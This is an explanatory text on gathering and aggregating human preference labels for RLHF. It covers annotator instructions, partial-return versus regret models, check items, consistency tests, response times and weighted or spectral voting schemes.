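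The annotator pool needs to represent the public for some tasks but not others. Anyone can see which of two Breakout clips shows more bricks being destroyed, but passengers, cyclists and elderly pedestrians may well disagree about how closely a car should be allowed to pass a cyclist. The Uni-RLHF workers were all between 18 and 45. The participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for studies, had to live in the United States and speak fluent English. Neither group would be a good basis for deciding how a delivery robot should behave around elderly people in Osaka.

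### Pay and ethics review

For the delivery-game experiments, the researchers aimed to pay $15 an hour, so they set fixed payments based on the median time a pilot group took. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an open marketplace for small online jobs, received $5, equivalent to 20 minutes at that rate. Those on Prolific received $7.50 (30 minutes) for a version with extra training and $3.75 (15 minutes) for a version without it.

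A fixed payment rewards speed. Someone who needs 40 minutes for the $5 job earns $7.50 an hour, while someone who clicks through it in 10 minutes earns $30 an hour. Some workers are slow because they replay the clips, and hourly pay with a generous time limit would avoid penalising them.

Discarded answers add to the cost. If the project pays $3.75 to everyone who finishes, 60 people cost $225, or $8.33 for each of the 27 usable participants. Stricter screening at the start may not help much. The Mechanical Turk experiment only admitted people with an approval rating of at least 99% and at least 100 completed studies, and the researchers still considered a comprehension test necessary.

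University researchers normally need approval from an ethics board before they study people. The board checks, among other things, that participants know what they are agreeing to. The delivery-game experiments had this approval, but by mistake the Mechanical Turk participants never saw the approved consent form. The researchers reported the error to the board, which let them use the data. They also lost the answers they had filtered out of that experiment, so they couldn't report how many people they had excluded. Software can prevent both problems by showing the first clip only after a participant consents, and by marking rejected answers instead of deleting them.

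The consent form's description of the study's purpose may also affect people's answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their choices when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted. Participants have a right to know the purpose, so the practical rule is to describe it to everyone in the same words.

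### How Uni-RLHF prepared its workers

Each Uni-RLHF worker received a task, a description of its goal and written standards for judging it. The researchers also labelled five examples per task and explained their reasoning in detail. For Atari games, workers practised for at least ten minutes, and the researchers supplied a link to a video and a program for playing. Someone who has played Breakout knows that a hole in the side of the wall lets the ball bounce around above the bricks and destroy many of them at once, which isn't obvious from a two-second clip.

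The goal for the two-legged walking robot was to move as far to the right as possible while using little energy. The rules for comparing two clips were roughly these:

1. If one robot walks normally and the other is about to fall or walks abnormally, for example on one leg, choose the normal walker, even if it covers less distance.
2. If both walk steadily, choose the one that moves further.
3. If both are close to falling or walk abnormally, choose the one that keeps a normal posture for longer or travels further.
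4. If this doesn't settle the question, "equal" is allowed.

Suppose the robot on the left hops 6 metres on one leg, while the robot on the right walks 4 metres on both. A worker who had read only the goal would probably choose the left clip because that robot went farther. Under the first rule, the worker should choose the clip on the right, and doesn't have to decide how much extra distance would make up for hopping.

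Now suppose the robot on the right walks normally for three seconds and then starts to topple. Both clips show a problem, so the third rule applies. The right robot kept a normal posture for longer, but the left one travelled further, and the word "or" in the rule doesn't settle which matters more. Careful workers could choose left, right or, under the last rule, "equal" without making a mistake.

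The driving rules have a similar gap. For cars on a straight road, a worker should prefer the faster car if the average speeds differ by more than 3 metres a second. Otherwise, the worker should prefer the car that stays in the goal's lane. The worker may answer "equal" if lane use is similar and the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres a second. No rule applies if both cars stay in the goal's lane and one is faster by 1 metre a second, although the faster car gains 5 metres in 5 seconds, which is easy to see.

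Instruction writers tend to miss such gaps because they already know what they mean. They can find them by having three outsiders label the same 50 pairs, which takes about 20 minutes of labelling in total, and then looking at every pair on which the outsiders disagree. Some disagreements will be slips. The others show where the instructions need another sentence, or where the writers haven't decided what they want.

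### The left-turn experiment

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of their preparation on one driving task, in which a car turns left at a crossing and has to reach a goal in a particular lane. First, they labelled 300 segments themselves. They then had five crowd annotators label 100 segments in each of three settings:

- The annotators saw only the task description.
- They also saw the five examples with the experts' analysis.
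- They saw the description and examples, and the researchers filtered out labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on check items.

Yuan and colleagues report that each addition improved accuracy significantly, and that labels in the last setting agreed with the experts' 98% of the time. They show the accuracies for the first two settings only in a chart. If all five people answered 100 queries in every setting, 98% means 10 disagreements in 500 answers.

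With only five people, though, one person's mistake can noticeably change the average. If four of them agree with the experts 98% of the time and the fifth misreads a rule and agrees only 70% of the time, the average falls to 92.4%. The description of the experiment also doesn't make clear whether the same people worked through all three settings. If they did, practice may have helped.

The filter removes labels that disagree with the experts' labels, so it can raise average accuracy without any worker improving. If five workers have accuracies of 99%, 98%, 97%, 85% and 80%, their average is 91.8%, and dropping the two least accurate raises it to 98%. Filtering is still worthwhile because it gives the project better labels, but the improvement in the last step isn't evidence of better instruction. The examples are a fairer test of instruction because the researchers didn't exclude anyone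 at that step.

The left-turn task was also easy to judge, because its rules depend on whether a car finishes, crashes or leaves the road, and then on which car is faster. Agreement would probably be lower for a walking robot, where workers have to decide what counts as abnormal. And since the experts who wrote the rules also supplied the correct answers, the 98% shows that people can follow the rules, but not that the rules describe what people want from a car.

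### What people judge by

Without rules, annotators have to decide for themselves what makes a clip better. They may go by the clip's summed reward, which researchers call its partial return because it covers only part of an episode, or by its regret. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip A is

$$\text{regret}(A) = V(\text{start}) - \big(R(A) + V(\text{end})\big)$$

R(A) is the partial return, and V is the highest return the agent could still collect from a given position. Perfect behaviour has a regret of 0. In the Bradley-Terry formula, regret replaces return, and the clip with the lower regret is more likely to be preferred.

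The two accounts can differ sharply. For example, suppose a van on a grid loses 1 point for entering a square of ordinary road and 2 for a square of brick, and earns 50 for reaching its destination. Three brick squares separate it from the destination, so its best possible score is −6 + 50 = 44.

In clip A, the van crosses the three brick squares and stops next to the destination. Its partial return is −6, and it can still earn 50. In clip B, it drives three squares along the ordinary road in the opposite direction. Its partial return is higher, at −3, but if the best route from there leads back the same way, it can still earn at most −3 − 6 + 50 = 41.

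| | Clip A: towards the destination | Clip B: away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −6 | −3 |
| Best return still possible | 50 | 41 |
| Regret | 44 − (−6 + 50) = 0 | 44 − (−3 + 41) = 6 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 5% | 95% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Most people would surely pick clip A. Regret comes closer to this intuition because it counts the trip back, which lies outside the clip.

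The two accounts also differ on luck. By partial return, a winning lottery ticket is better than a losing one. Regret depends on the decision to buy, so both tickets score the same, and not buying may be better than either. Both measures are useful, since partial return shows that winning is good and regret shows that playing is unwise.

Partial return has another weakness that affects which clips a project needs. Suppose the reward model adds 2 points to every step, so that an ordinary square earns 1 point instead of losing 1. If the clips are equally long, both partial returns rise by the same amount and the predicted answers don't change. But the best policy is now to drive around forever. Comparisons between equally long clips can't correct this error, so the project needs some pairs in which one clip ends early, for example because the van reaches its destination.

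Uni-RLHF's rules mix several standards. Choosing the steady walker that travels further is close to partial return. Rejecting a robot that is about to fall takes the future into account, as regret does. When two four-legged robots in a maze are both walking normally towards the target, the rules favour the closer one. A robot that starts 2 metres away and advances 1 metre therefore beats one that starts 10 metres away and advances 7. This standard is neither partial return nor regret, because it credits the robot for a fortunate start.

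### A test on Mechanical Turk

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested the two accounts with people on Mechanical Turk. The game was a delivery task on a 10-by-10 grid. It used the rewards from the example and added coins worth 1 point, roadblocks worth −1 and sheep that ended the game with a loss of 50. The researchers described the points as dollars. Participants first drove the van on small practice maps, each teaching one or two ideas, before playing twice on the real map. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

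The researchers excluded people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They then calculated how well each account predicted the answers, using the cross-entropy loss averaged over all answers:

| Account | Loss per answer | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
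| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss back into a probability. Regret did better, but was only modestly ahead of chance, so much of what people did remains unexplained. This may be partly because people were careless and partly because some pairs were close.

A second analysis gives a clearer reason to doubt partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the researchers found that people's choices still varied with how much each clip improved or worsened the van's prospects. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs large enough to test. Partial return ignores these prospects, so it can't account for the pattern.

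Participants in this study knew the exact value of every square. A crowd worker watching a walking robot has no such information, so may find regret harder to judge. The researchers partly allowed for this by designing the game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to find.

### Teaching people to answer by one account

If people don't judge by partial return, a team can change the software or ask people to judge differently. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tried the second approach with the same delivery game. It aimed to change how people turned known rewards into answers, without changing the rewards.

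In the first experiment, the screen showed either the partial return or the regret of each clip, while a control group saw neither. Computing these numbers requires a known reward, so a real project couldn't use this method, but the experiment shows how easily people can be influenced.

In the second experiment, each group learned a different rule for comparing clips. The partial return group practised calculating the "score so far" for three clips. They then compared six pairs by their own judgement, read the rule with a worked example, and compared six more pairs with feedback. After a warning about common mistakes, such as choosing a van because it might score more later, they compared a final six practice pairs. The regret group followed the same steps with the "biggest possible final score", which adds the score so far to the most the van could still earn. In a follow-up, participants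 learned the rules in the delivery game and then gave their answers in a space game with different rewards.

The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's answers matched the account in each row, with and without the change.

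| Change | Account | Participants (changed / control) | Match in control group | Match after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
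| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, regret matched the answers better than partial return did, so there was less room to push people towards regret. Only showing the numbers on the screen had a large effect in that direction. Training people to use partial return worked well, even in a new game. Changing a single question moved answers by 10 percentage points, a large effect for no added expense. A team that rewords its question halfway through a collection could therefore shift the answers it gets.

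Regret training had no effect in the new game, and the researchers suspect fatigue was the reason. On a seven-point scale of how difficult it was to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The regret group also felt less able to work out the number they had learned. Asking people to judge the better decision by intuition might be less tiring than asking them to calculate, but changing the wording alone didn't work here. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the match with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% when the question asked about "better decision-making", although this could be chance.

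The significance tests for the training experiments treat each answer as independent evidence, although the roughly 500 answers in a group came from only ten people. In the first experiment, the researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Regret training may have reduced exclusions by helping people understand the game, but the comparison still isn't quite fair because the remaining control group was more strictly selected than the regret group.

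Answers that fit the assumed account better usually led to better learned rewards, with one exception. In the first training experiment, people trained on partial return gave answers that matched it much better than the control group's did, but the rewards learned from those answers were worse. The researchers think the clips included too few pairs in which one van arrived early, so the answers couldn't determine the value of an extra step. Adding 50 synthetic comparisons of this kind helped. A team that teaches annotators a rule therefore also has to choose clips that suit it.

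Training also takes time. Participants needed about twice as long when they had to learn an account. An extra 15 minutes of training at $15 an hour adds 7.5 cents to the cost of each answer if a person gives 50 answers, but 0.75 cents if they give 500. This favours a managed team over an open platform where most people do one short job.

Researchers can also change the software instead of training annotators. Hejna and colleagues (2023) used the regret account to derive a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without working out the best possible return after every update. This approach seems more natural where annotators can recognise good decisions, since untrained annotators' answers were already closer to regret.

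### Do detailed rules erase people's judgment?

If workers only apply the researchers' rules, a program could often do the same job faster and at no cost. Some of Uni-RLHF's instructions come close to being such rules. In Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert, workers were told to prefer the clip with the higher score, which the game already records. Filtering then removes workers who judge the clips differently, so the final dataset, though labeled by a hundred people, may contain little except the researchers' own opinion.

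The training experiments support part of this worry. In the first one, participants who had learned to judge by partial return rated their agreement with the rule at an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), compared with 6.3 for the regret group. In the new game, people followed the partial-return rule in 86% of their answers but rated their agreement at 4.8. They were evidently willing to give answers they didn't fully believe in, and the stored labels would not show this.

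But without instruction, workers' answers can reflect misunderstandings as well as preferences. A worker who prefers the hopping robot may like it better, or may not realise that a robot moving like that usually falls a second later. The participant in Lyu and colleagues' study changed his mind about knocked-over cans because he had learned something about the robot, while his values stayed the same. The 33 people excluded from the delivery game had all received lessons and played practice rounds, yet many of them still misunderstood it. Without the lessons, their answers would have looked like everyone else's preferences.

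Rules can also leave room for judgment. The instructions for the walking robot let workers decide what "abnormal" means, which is hard to program and is a large part of what people contribute. In the left-turn task, agents trained on crowd labels reached the goal more often than agents trained on synthetic ones (70% against 52%). Human judgment may not explain this difference, because the scripted teacher used the eight-term reward instead of the written rules, and the rules may have been better than the reward. Finding out what people added would require training an agent on labels from a program that follows the same rules.

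Separating facts from verdicts helps when instructing annotators. Workers need to know what the robot is trying to do, what usually happens after a stumble, and which events a short clip can hide. Teaching them this informs their answers without telling them what to prefer. A verdict, such as "a normal walk always beats a longer one", replaces their judgment with the project's. That is reasonable when the project has the right to decide, as with a safety requirement, or when it needs consistent answers to a question few people care about. It makes less sense when the project is trying to learn what people want, for example how close to pedestrians a robot should drive.

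A pilot can show which verdicts people would accept. Ten workers learn only the facts, take a comprehension test and compare 50 pairs. They then read the draft rules and mark the pairs where they disagree with them. With half an hour of teaching each and 8 seconds per answer, this takes about six hours of workers' time in total and costs $92 at $15 an hour, plus the time for the test and for reading the rules. If most of the people who reject a rule failed the test, the explanation of the task probably needs work. If people who passed reject it too, the project should reconsider the rule itself before paying for thousands of answers that follow it.

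## Checking answers and combining them across annotators

Even well-trained annotators give answers that look wrong. Suppose one robot walks steadily, another falls over, and a worker chooses the one that fell. The worker may have looked away, misread the question or grown tired after two hours of clips. Some workers press buttons at random to finish sooner, and a few may prefer the way the robot moved before it fell. The stored label is the same in every case, but the right response could range from dropping the worker to changing the reward.

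### Causes and their traces

A single answer rarely reveals its cause, but a worker's answers taken together often do.

| Cause | Typical trace | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Errors on easy pairs, answers given before the clips could finish, long runs of one button | Warn the worker, then stop sending queries |
| Misunderstanding | Errors on every pair that involves the same rule | Explain the rule and relabel those pairs |
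| Fatigue | More errors and more "equal" answers late in a session, with a recovery after a break | Shorten the sessions |
| Hard query | Many workers replay the clips and split, and the same person may answer differently next time | Store a tie, or leave the pair out |
| Ill will | Accuracy far below 50% on easy pairs, or errors that all favour one outcome | Exclude the worker |
| Different preference | Correct answers on matters of fact, steady answers to repeats, disagreement only where two values conflict | Keep the answers and record the disagreement |

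Some of these traces overlap. A worker who thinks the task is to pick the worse clip gets nearly every easy pair wrong, and so does a saboteur. The honest mistake is probably more common, since sabotage earns nothing extra. A short message to the worker is usually enough to find out which it is. A very fast answer isn't always careless, because a robot may fall in the first half-second of a clip.

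To detect fatigue, a team has to spread its check items over the whole session. A worker who takes 8 seconds per answer gives 225 answers in half an hour. With one check item for every ten queries, about 20 of those answers are to check items, which is enough to detect only a very large drop in one worker's accuracy. Across 30 workers, the first and last half-hours each contain about 600 check items. If accuracy starts at 90%, a drop of more than about 3.5 percentage points is then unlikely to be due to chance.

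Tiredness may also change what people like, as well as how carefully they look. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest this for people who label text. They present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements. If all the workers are under the same strain, their judgments could shift in the same direction, and a check based on agreement would not detect the shift. In a video task, after two hours of watching slow walking, a whole crowd might start to favour clips in which something happens. Showing each worker the queries in a different random order at least keeps such a drift from affecting one kind of behaviour more than another.

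### Check items

Suppose a worker answers n check items and must get at least m right. If the worker's accuracy is p, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, someone who guesses between left and right passes 5.5% of the time, and a worker with 90% accuracy fails 7.0% of the time. If the test has 20 questions and the pass mark is 16, these figures fall to 0.6% and 4.3%. The table also includes a mediocre worker and a longer test.

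| Accuracy | Passes with 8 in 10 | Passes with 16 in 20 | Passes with 40 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.001% |
| 75% | 52.6% | 41.5% | 26.2% |
| 90% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 99.1% |

A short test catches most guessers but is poor at separating mediocre workers from good ones. Even with 50 items, a quarter of workers with only 75% accuracy pass.

Repeating a short test causes a different problem, because even accurate workers are likely to fail at least once. A worker who answers 2,000 queries also sees 200 check items, which make 20 tests of ten items each. If the project dismisses anyone who fails once, it will lose 77% of its 90%-accurate workers before they finish. Pooling the 200 items works much better because it estimates each worker's accuracy to within about 4 percentage points.

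Check items measure accuracy only on the kind of pair they contain. Experts tend to pick clear cases, so a worker who gets 95% of them right may get only 65% right when both robots walk well. Adding difficult items helps if several experts have answered them independently and agreed. The project also needs many check items, because workers start to recognise a clip they have seen five times.

High scores, such as the 98% in Uni-RLHF's left-turn task, show only that annotators agree with the experts. For questions of taste, a team can instead check annotators with factual questions, such as which car crashed. An annotator who answers correctly was evidently watching, even if they then prefer the slower car.

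A team also has to budget for the answers it will remove. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared chatbot answers, removed 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. The cost estimate for the walking task allowed for a similar share, 15%. The share may be higher or lower for video tasks.

### Answers from software

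Workers can also use an AI model to do the job, or run a program that presses the buttons for them. Check items offer little protection because they test whether answers are right, not who gave them. A program with 90% accuracy passes the ten-item test 93% of the time, as often as a careful person does.

When annotators use the same model to answer, the main harm is that their answers are no longer independent. If three people who are each right 80% of the time judge a pair separately, any two of them will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and their majority will be right 89.6% of the time. If all three pass the clips to the same model, and it is also right 80% of the time, they will nearly always agree and their majority will be right only about 80% of the time. The project will have paid three people for what is effectively one answer, when it could have run the model itself for far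 less. The high agreement will also make the labels look unusually reliable.

A pair of workers who agree much more often than their accuracies would predict is worth checking. Very regular answering times and almost perfect consistency on repeated queries would also be suspicious. Clips in which a robot stumbles for a quarter of a second might catch models that process only a few frames, but not ones that process every frame. None of these signs is proof, since careful people with the same taste also agree a lot. A managed team is probably a better safeguard than more sophisticated tests.

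### Asking the same question twice

If people have a fixed preference for every pair and express it correctly with probability p, they will give the same answer twice with probability

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Repeated queries therefore show how often people depart from their own judgment, and nobody needs to know the right answer.

In one study of a text task, people often disagreed with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and compared the same chatbot answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

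With a = 0.68, the formula gives p = 0.8, so one answer in five would be a slip. This slightly overstates the rate of slips, because the study also counted a switch to "about the same" as a change. The sample is also small, so the margin of error on the 68% is at least 10 points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in two existing text datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the same person had scored very similar material at least 15 points apart. In one dataset 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in the other 36% were. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harmfulness score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and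 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such answers aren't preferences. Some people have no opinion and answer only because they have to. Others make up their minds on the spot, based on whatever they notice. A third group has a stable view but interprets the question differently, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "kind" instead of "informative". Repeating a question can't detect this third group, because they answer the same way every time.

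Researchers sorted 44 cases in which a person had scored the same exchange inconsistently. They judged that 25 showed no real opinion, 14 showed an opinion formed on the spot, 4 came from confusion about the task, and 1 showed a real but unsettled view. These shares cover only inconsistent scores, so they don't mean that most feedback reflects no real opinion.

Dropping the least consistent annotators changed the results. In the dataset on harmfulness, the more consistent half gave scores 13 points higher on average. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtered verdicts train a better model. They also report that inconsistency remained among people who passed attention checks, and that personal characteristics barely predicted it.

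People may judge some videos more consistently than text. In Lyu and colleagues' study, people using the plain screen repeated 79% of their choices about a robot arm, but within one session rather than after three days. Anyone can check again later whether a robot fell. Judging whether a car drives considerately is more like judging text, and a worker may have no view on it until asked.

Repeated queries also give a baseline for agreement between annotators. If annotators agree with themselves 68% of the time, two annotators with identical preferences would also agree about 68% of the time. If they actually agree on 65% of pairs, differences in taste explain almost none of their disagreement. But if each repeats 90% of their own answers and they still agree on only 65%, their preferences or their reading of the instructions must differ. Repeating one query in twenty adds 5% to the labelling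 time and, for 2,000 queries with three annotators each, produces 300 repeats.

### Response time and agreement

The time an answer takes costs nothing to record, and there is a good theoretical reason to use it. In the model that Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adopt from psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence for one option or the other until it reaches a threshold. The evidence builds faster when one option is much better. If r is the difference in reward and a the threshold, the average decision time is

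$$E[T] = \frac{a \tanh(a r)}{r}$$

and the chance of choosing the better option follows the Bradley-Terry curve. With a = 1, a perfectly even pair takes 1 unit of time on average. A pair that people get right 88% of the time takes 0.76 units, and one they get right 95% of the time takes 0.60. Sawarni and colleagues found that adding times to the choices improved learning in tests on synthetic data and image preferences.

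But individual response times are very noisy. In this model, the time for an even pair has a standard deviation of about 0.8 units, twice the difference in average time between an even pair and a 95% pair. Real response times also vary with each person's speed, internet connection and breaks.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the differences in speed by comparing each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times. Their method ranks each annotator's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger differences in reward. They tested it on MultiPref, a text dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared pairs of chatbot answers, with four workers for each pair.

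Agreement among annotators was a much better sign of preference strength than response time, which was not useful. When the ranking used the number of annotators who agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on a separate benchmark than with ordinary Bradley-Terry training. It also matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

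Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref was an unfair test of response time, because workers also had to fill in categories and reasons before they finished. A screen with three buttons would give cleaner times. With video, workers also have to wait for the clips to play, and they often replay them. If people need 4 seconds to watch and 4 to decide on an even pair, the model predicts a total of about 6.4 seconds, instead of 8, for a pair where one option is chosen 95% of the time, and a single replay would hide that difference.

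For video tasks, it therefore seems best to use response time mainly to catch answers given too early, and to measure the strength of a preference by how much annotators agree. Measuring agreement requires several answers for each pair of clips. An even split is also ambiguous, because the clips may be nearly equal, or half the crowd may want speed and the other half safety.

### What voting can and can't fix

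The usual way to combine several answers is a majority vote. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five, it is right 94.2% of the time.

Voting is less helpful when annotators differ in skill. Suppose three have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly one is wrong:

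| Who is right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378 |
| All but the third | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252 |
| All but the second | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.162 |
| All but the first | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 |
| Total | 0.834 |

The project pays three times as much in wages for a vote that is right 83.4% of the time, when the best annotator alone would be right 90% of the time.

Shared mistakes limit voting even more. Suppose three annotators again have 80% accuracy, but every annotator misjudges the same one pair in ten, perhaps because the camera hides the robot's foot. On the other pairs, each is right 88.9% of the time. The majority is then right on 86.9% of all pairs instead of 89.6%, and adding more annotators can't raise this above 90%.

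Voting also uses up answers that could have gone to new pairs. If workers are right 80% of the time, one answer gives 0.28 bits of information about which clip is better. Three answers to the same pair give 0.59 bits, while single answers to three different pairs give 0.83 bits in total. A team that only wants to train a reward model may do better with one answer per pair, as long as it has enough different clips. But unless several people answer some of the same pairs, the team can't measure agreement or compare its workers. A reasonable compromise is to send perhaps a fifth of the pairs to several people and the rest to one.

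### Weighting the votes

An accurate annotator should count for more, and probability theory gives the exact amount. Assume that either clip is equally likely to be the better one and that mistakes are independent. A vote for clip A from someone with accuracy p then multiplies the odds in A's favour by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each vote should have the weight

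$$w = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The three annotators get weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. The two lower weights add up to only 1.25, so the weaker annotators can never outvote the best one, and accuracy returns to 90%. Their votes still affect how certain the label is. If all three choose A, the chance that A is better is 96.9%. If the best annotator chooses A and the others choose B, it is 72%. The project can store these as (0.97, 0.03) and (0.72, 0.28), and the doubtful pair will have less influence on training with the Bradley-Terry loss.

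A weighted vote can overrule the most accurate annotator. If four annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, the three weaker ones have a combined weight of 2.54, compared with 2.20 for the strongest, so they outvote the strongest when all three disagree with it. The weighted vote is right 91.0% of the time, compared with 90% for the best annotator alone.

The formula also covers people who are worse than chance. Accuracy of 0.5 gives a weight of zero, and accuracy of 0.1 gives −2.20. Once the software reverses the answers of someone who is wrong nine times in ten, they are as informative as those of someone who is right that often.

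### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Check items provide one estimate of p, and the workers' agreement with one another provides another without any work from experts. Count each agreement between two annotators as +1 and each disagreement as −1, and average over all the pairs of clips they both judged. If their mistakes are independent, the expected average is

$$c_{12} = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

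For accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the three averages are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. A team that sees only these averages can recover the first annotator's accuracy:

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{12} \cdot c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08} = 0.64$$

The square root is 0.8, so p₁ = 0.9. The other two follow in the same way.

The team has to assume that most people are better than chance, because the square root could also be −0.8. All three annotators would then be worse than chance, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, but they would agree with each other just as often. The method also needs many shared queries. With 100 of them, a typical random error in each average is about 0.1, which is larger than the 0.08 in the formula's denominator. With 2,000, it is about 0.02.

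A well-known method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 starts with the majority answers and measures how often each annotator agrees with them. It then weights the votes by these accuracies to get better answers, measures the annotators against those answers, and repeats until the accuracies stabilize.

### Spectral weighting in Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, brought this idea to robots that learn from a crowd. Their method comes from a 2014 technique called the Spectral Meta-Learner. It works as follows:

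1. Every annotator answers every query, with +1 for the first clip and −1 for the second.
2. The software builds a table, the covariance matrix, that records how strongly each pair of annotators tends to agree.
3. It calculates the table's lead eigenvector, a list with one weight per annotator that captures the main pattern of agreement. People who agree with most of the others get large weights.
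4. For each query, it multiplies every answer by the annotator's weight and adds up the results. The sign of the sum is the crowd's answer.

The simulated annotators differed in how reliably they followed the built-in reward, how much they favoured the end of a clip, and how often they made accidental mistakes. Most were wrong on 15% to 40% of the pairs. The researchers based this range on a 2019 study in which people were wrong on 12% to 37%.

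They generated 100 random crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 annotators) for Walker, a two-legged robot. Spectral weighting made fewer mistakes than majority voting in about 90% of the crowds, and nearly always fewer than the best single annotator. The advantage was usually between 0 and 4 percentage points, and it grew when the annotators differed more in accuracy.

To see whether this affects behaviour, they trained three simulated robots with two crowds of 15 annotators. In one crowd, spectral weighting was about 4 points more accurate than majority voting, and all three robots got higher returns with it. In the other, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the robots' returns were closer too. Each average excludes the two best and two worst of ten runs, so the curves look steadier than the training was.

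The method suits large crowds better than small ones. For the annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, exact agreement figures give eigenvector weights in the ratio 1 : 0.93 : 0.60. The two weaker annotators can outvote the best, so the result is the same as a majority vote. With only three people, the three-way formula gives better weights.

Requiring every annotator to answer every query is expensive. At 8 seconds per query and $15 an hour, 2,000 queries cost $1,000 with 15 annotators and $200 with three. Chhan and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with having tested no real people.

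### Trusting, ignoring or flipping each annotator

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid the need for repeated labels. Their method learns a number α for each annotator at the same time as the reward model. The chance that annotator k prefers clip A is

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R(A) - R(B))}}$$

This resembles the reliability coefficient β that Ghosal and colleagues used, except that α can be negative. If A's return is 2 higher than B's, an annotator with α = 1 chooses A 88% of the time. An annotator with α = 0 chooses A 50% of the time, so the model gives their answers no weight. An annotator with α = −1 chooses A 12% of the time, so the model reverses their answers.

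The software adjusts α after each batch of answers by comparing them with its predictions. Suppose A scores 2 points above B and the annotator has α = 0.5, so the software predicts a 73% probability that the annotator will choose A. If the annotator chooses B, α falls by an amount proportional to 1.46, and if they choose A, it rises by an amount proportional to 0.54. α therefore stays at 0.5 if the annotator chooses A in 73% of such cases, rises if they choose A more often, and ends up below zero if they usually choose B.

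This method has the same sign ambiguity as the square root. Flipping the sign of every reward and every α (the trust placed in each annotator) leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the robot learns to do the opposite of what people want. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with equal trust in every annotator and a reward model that scores every clip at zero. The first steps are then an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, so the side with more annotators determines the sign.

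In simulations with four annotators, this start led the method to the right direction in all 200 runs when three annotators were reliable and one answered in reverse. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, it failed in all 200. When the reward model started with large random scores instead, the method found the right direction in only 36% of the runs with a reliable majority. Across all possible mixtures of ten annotators, the method was right about 99% of the time whenever reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when there were equal numbers of each.

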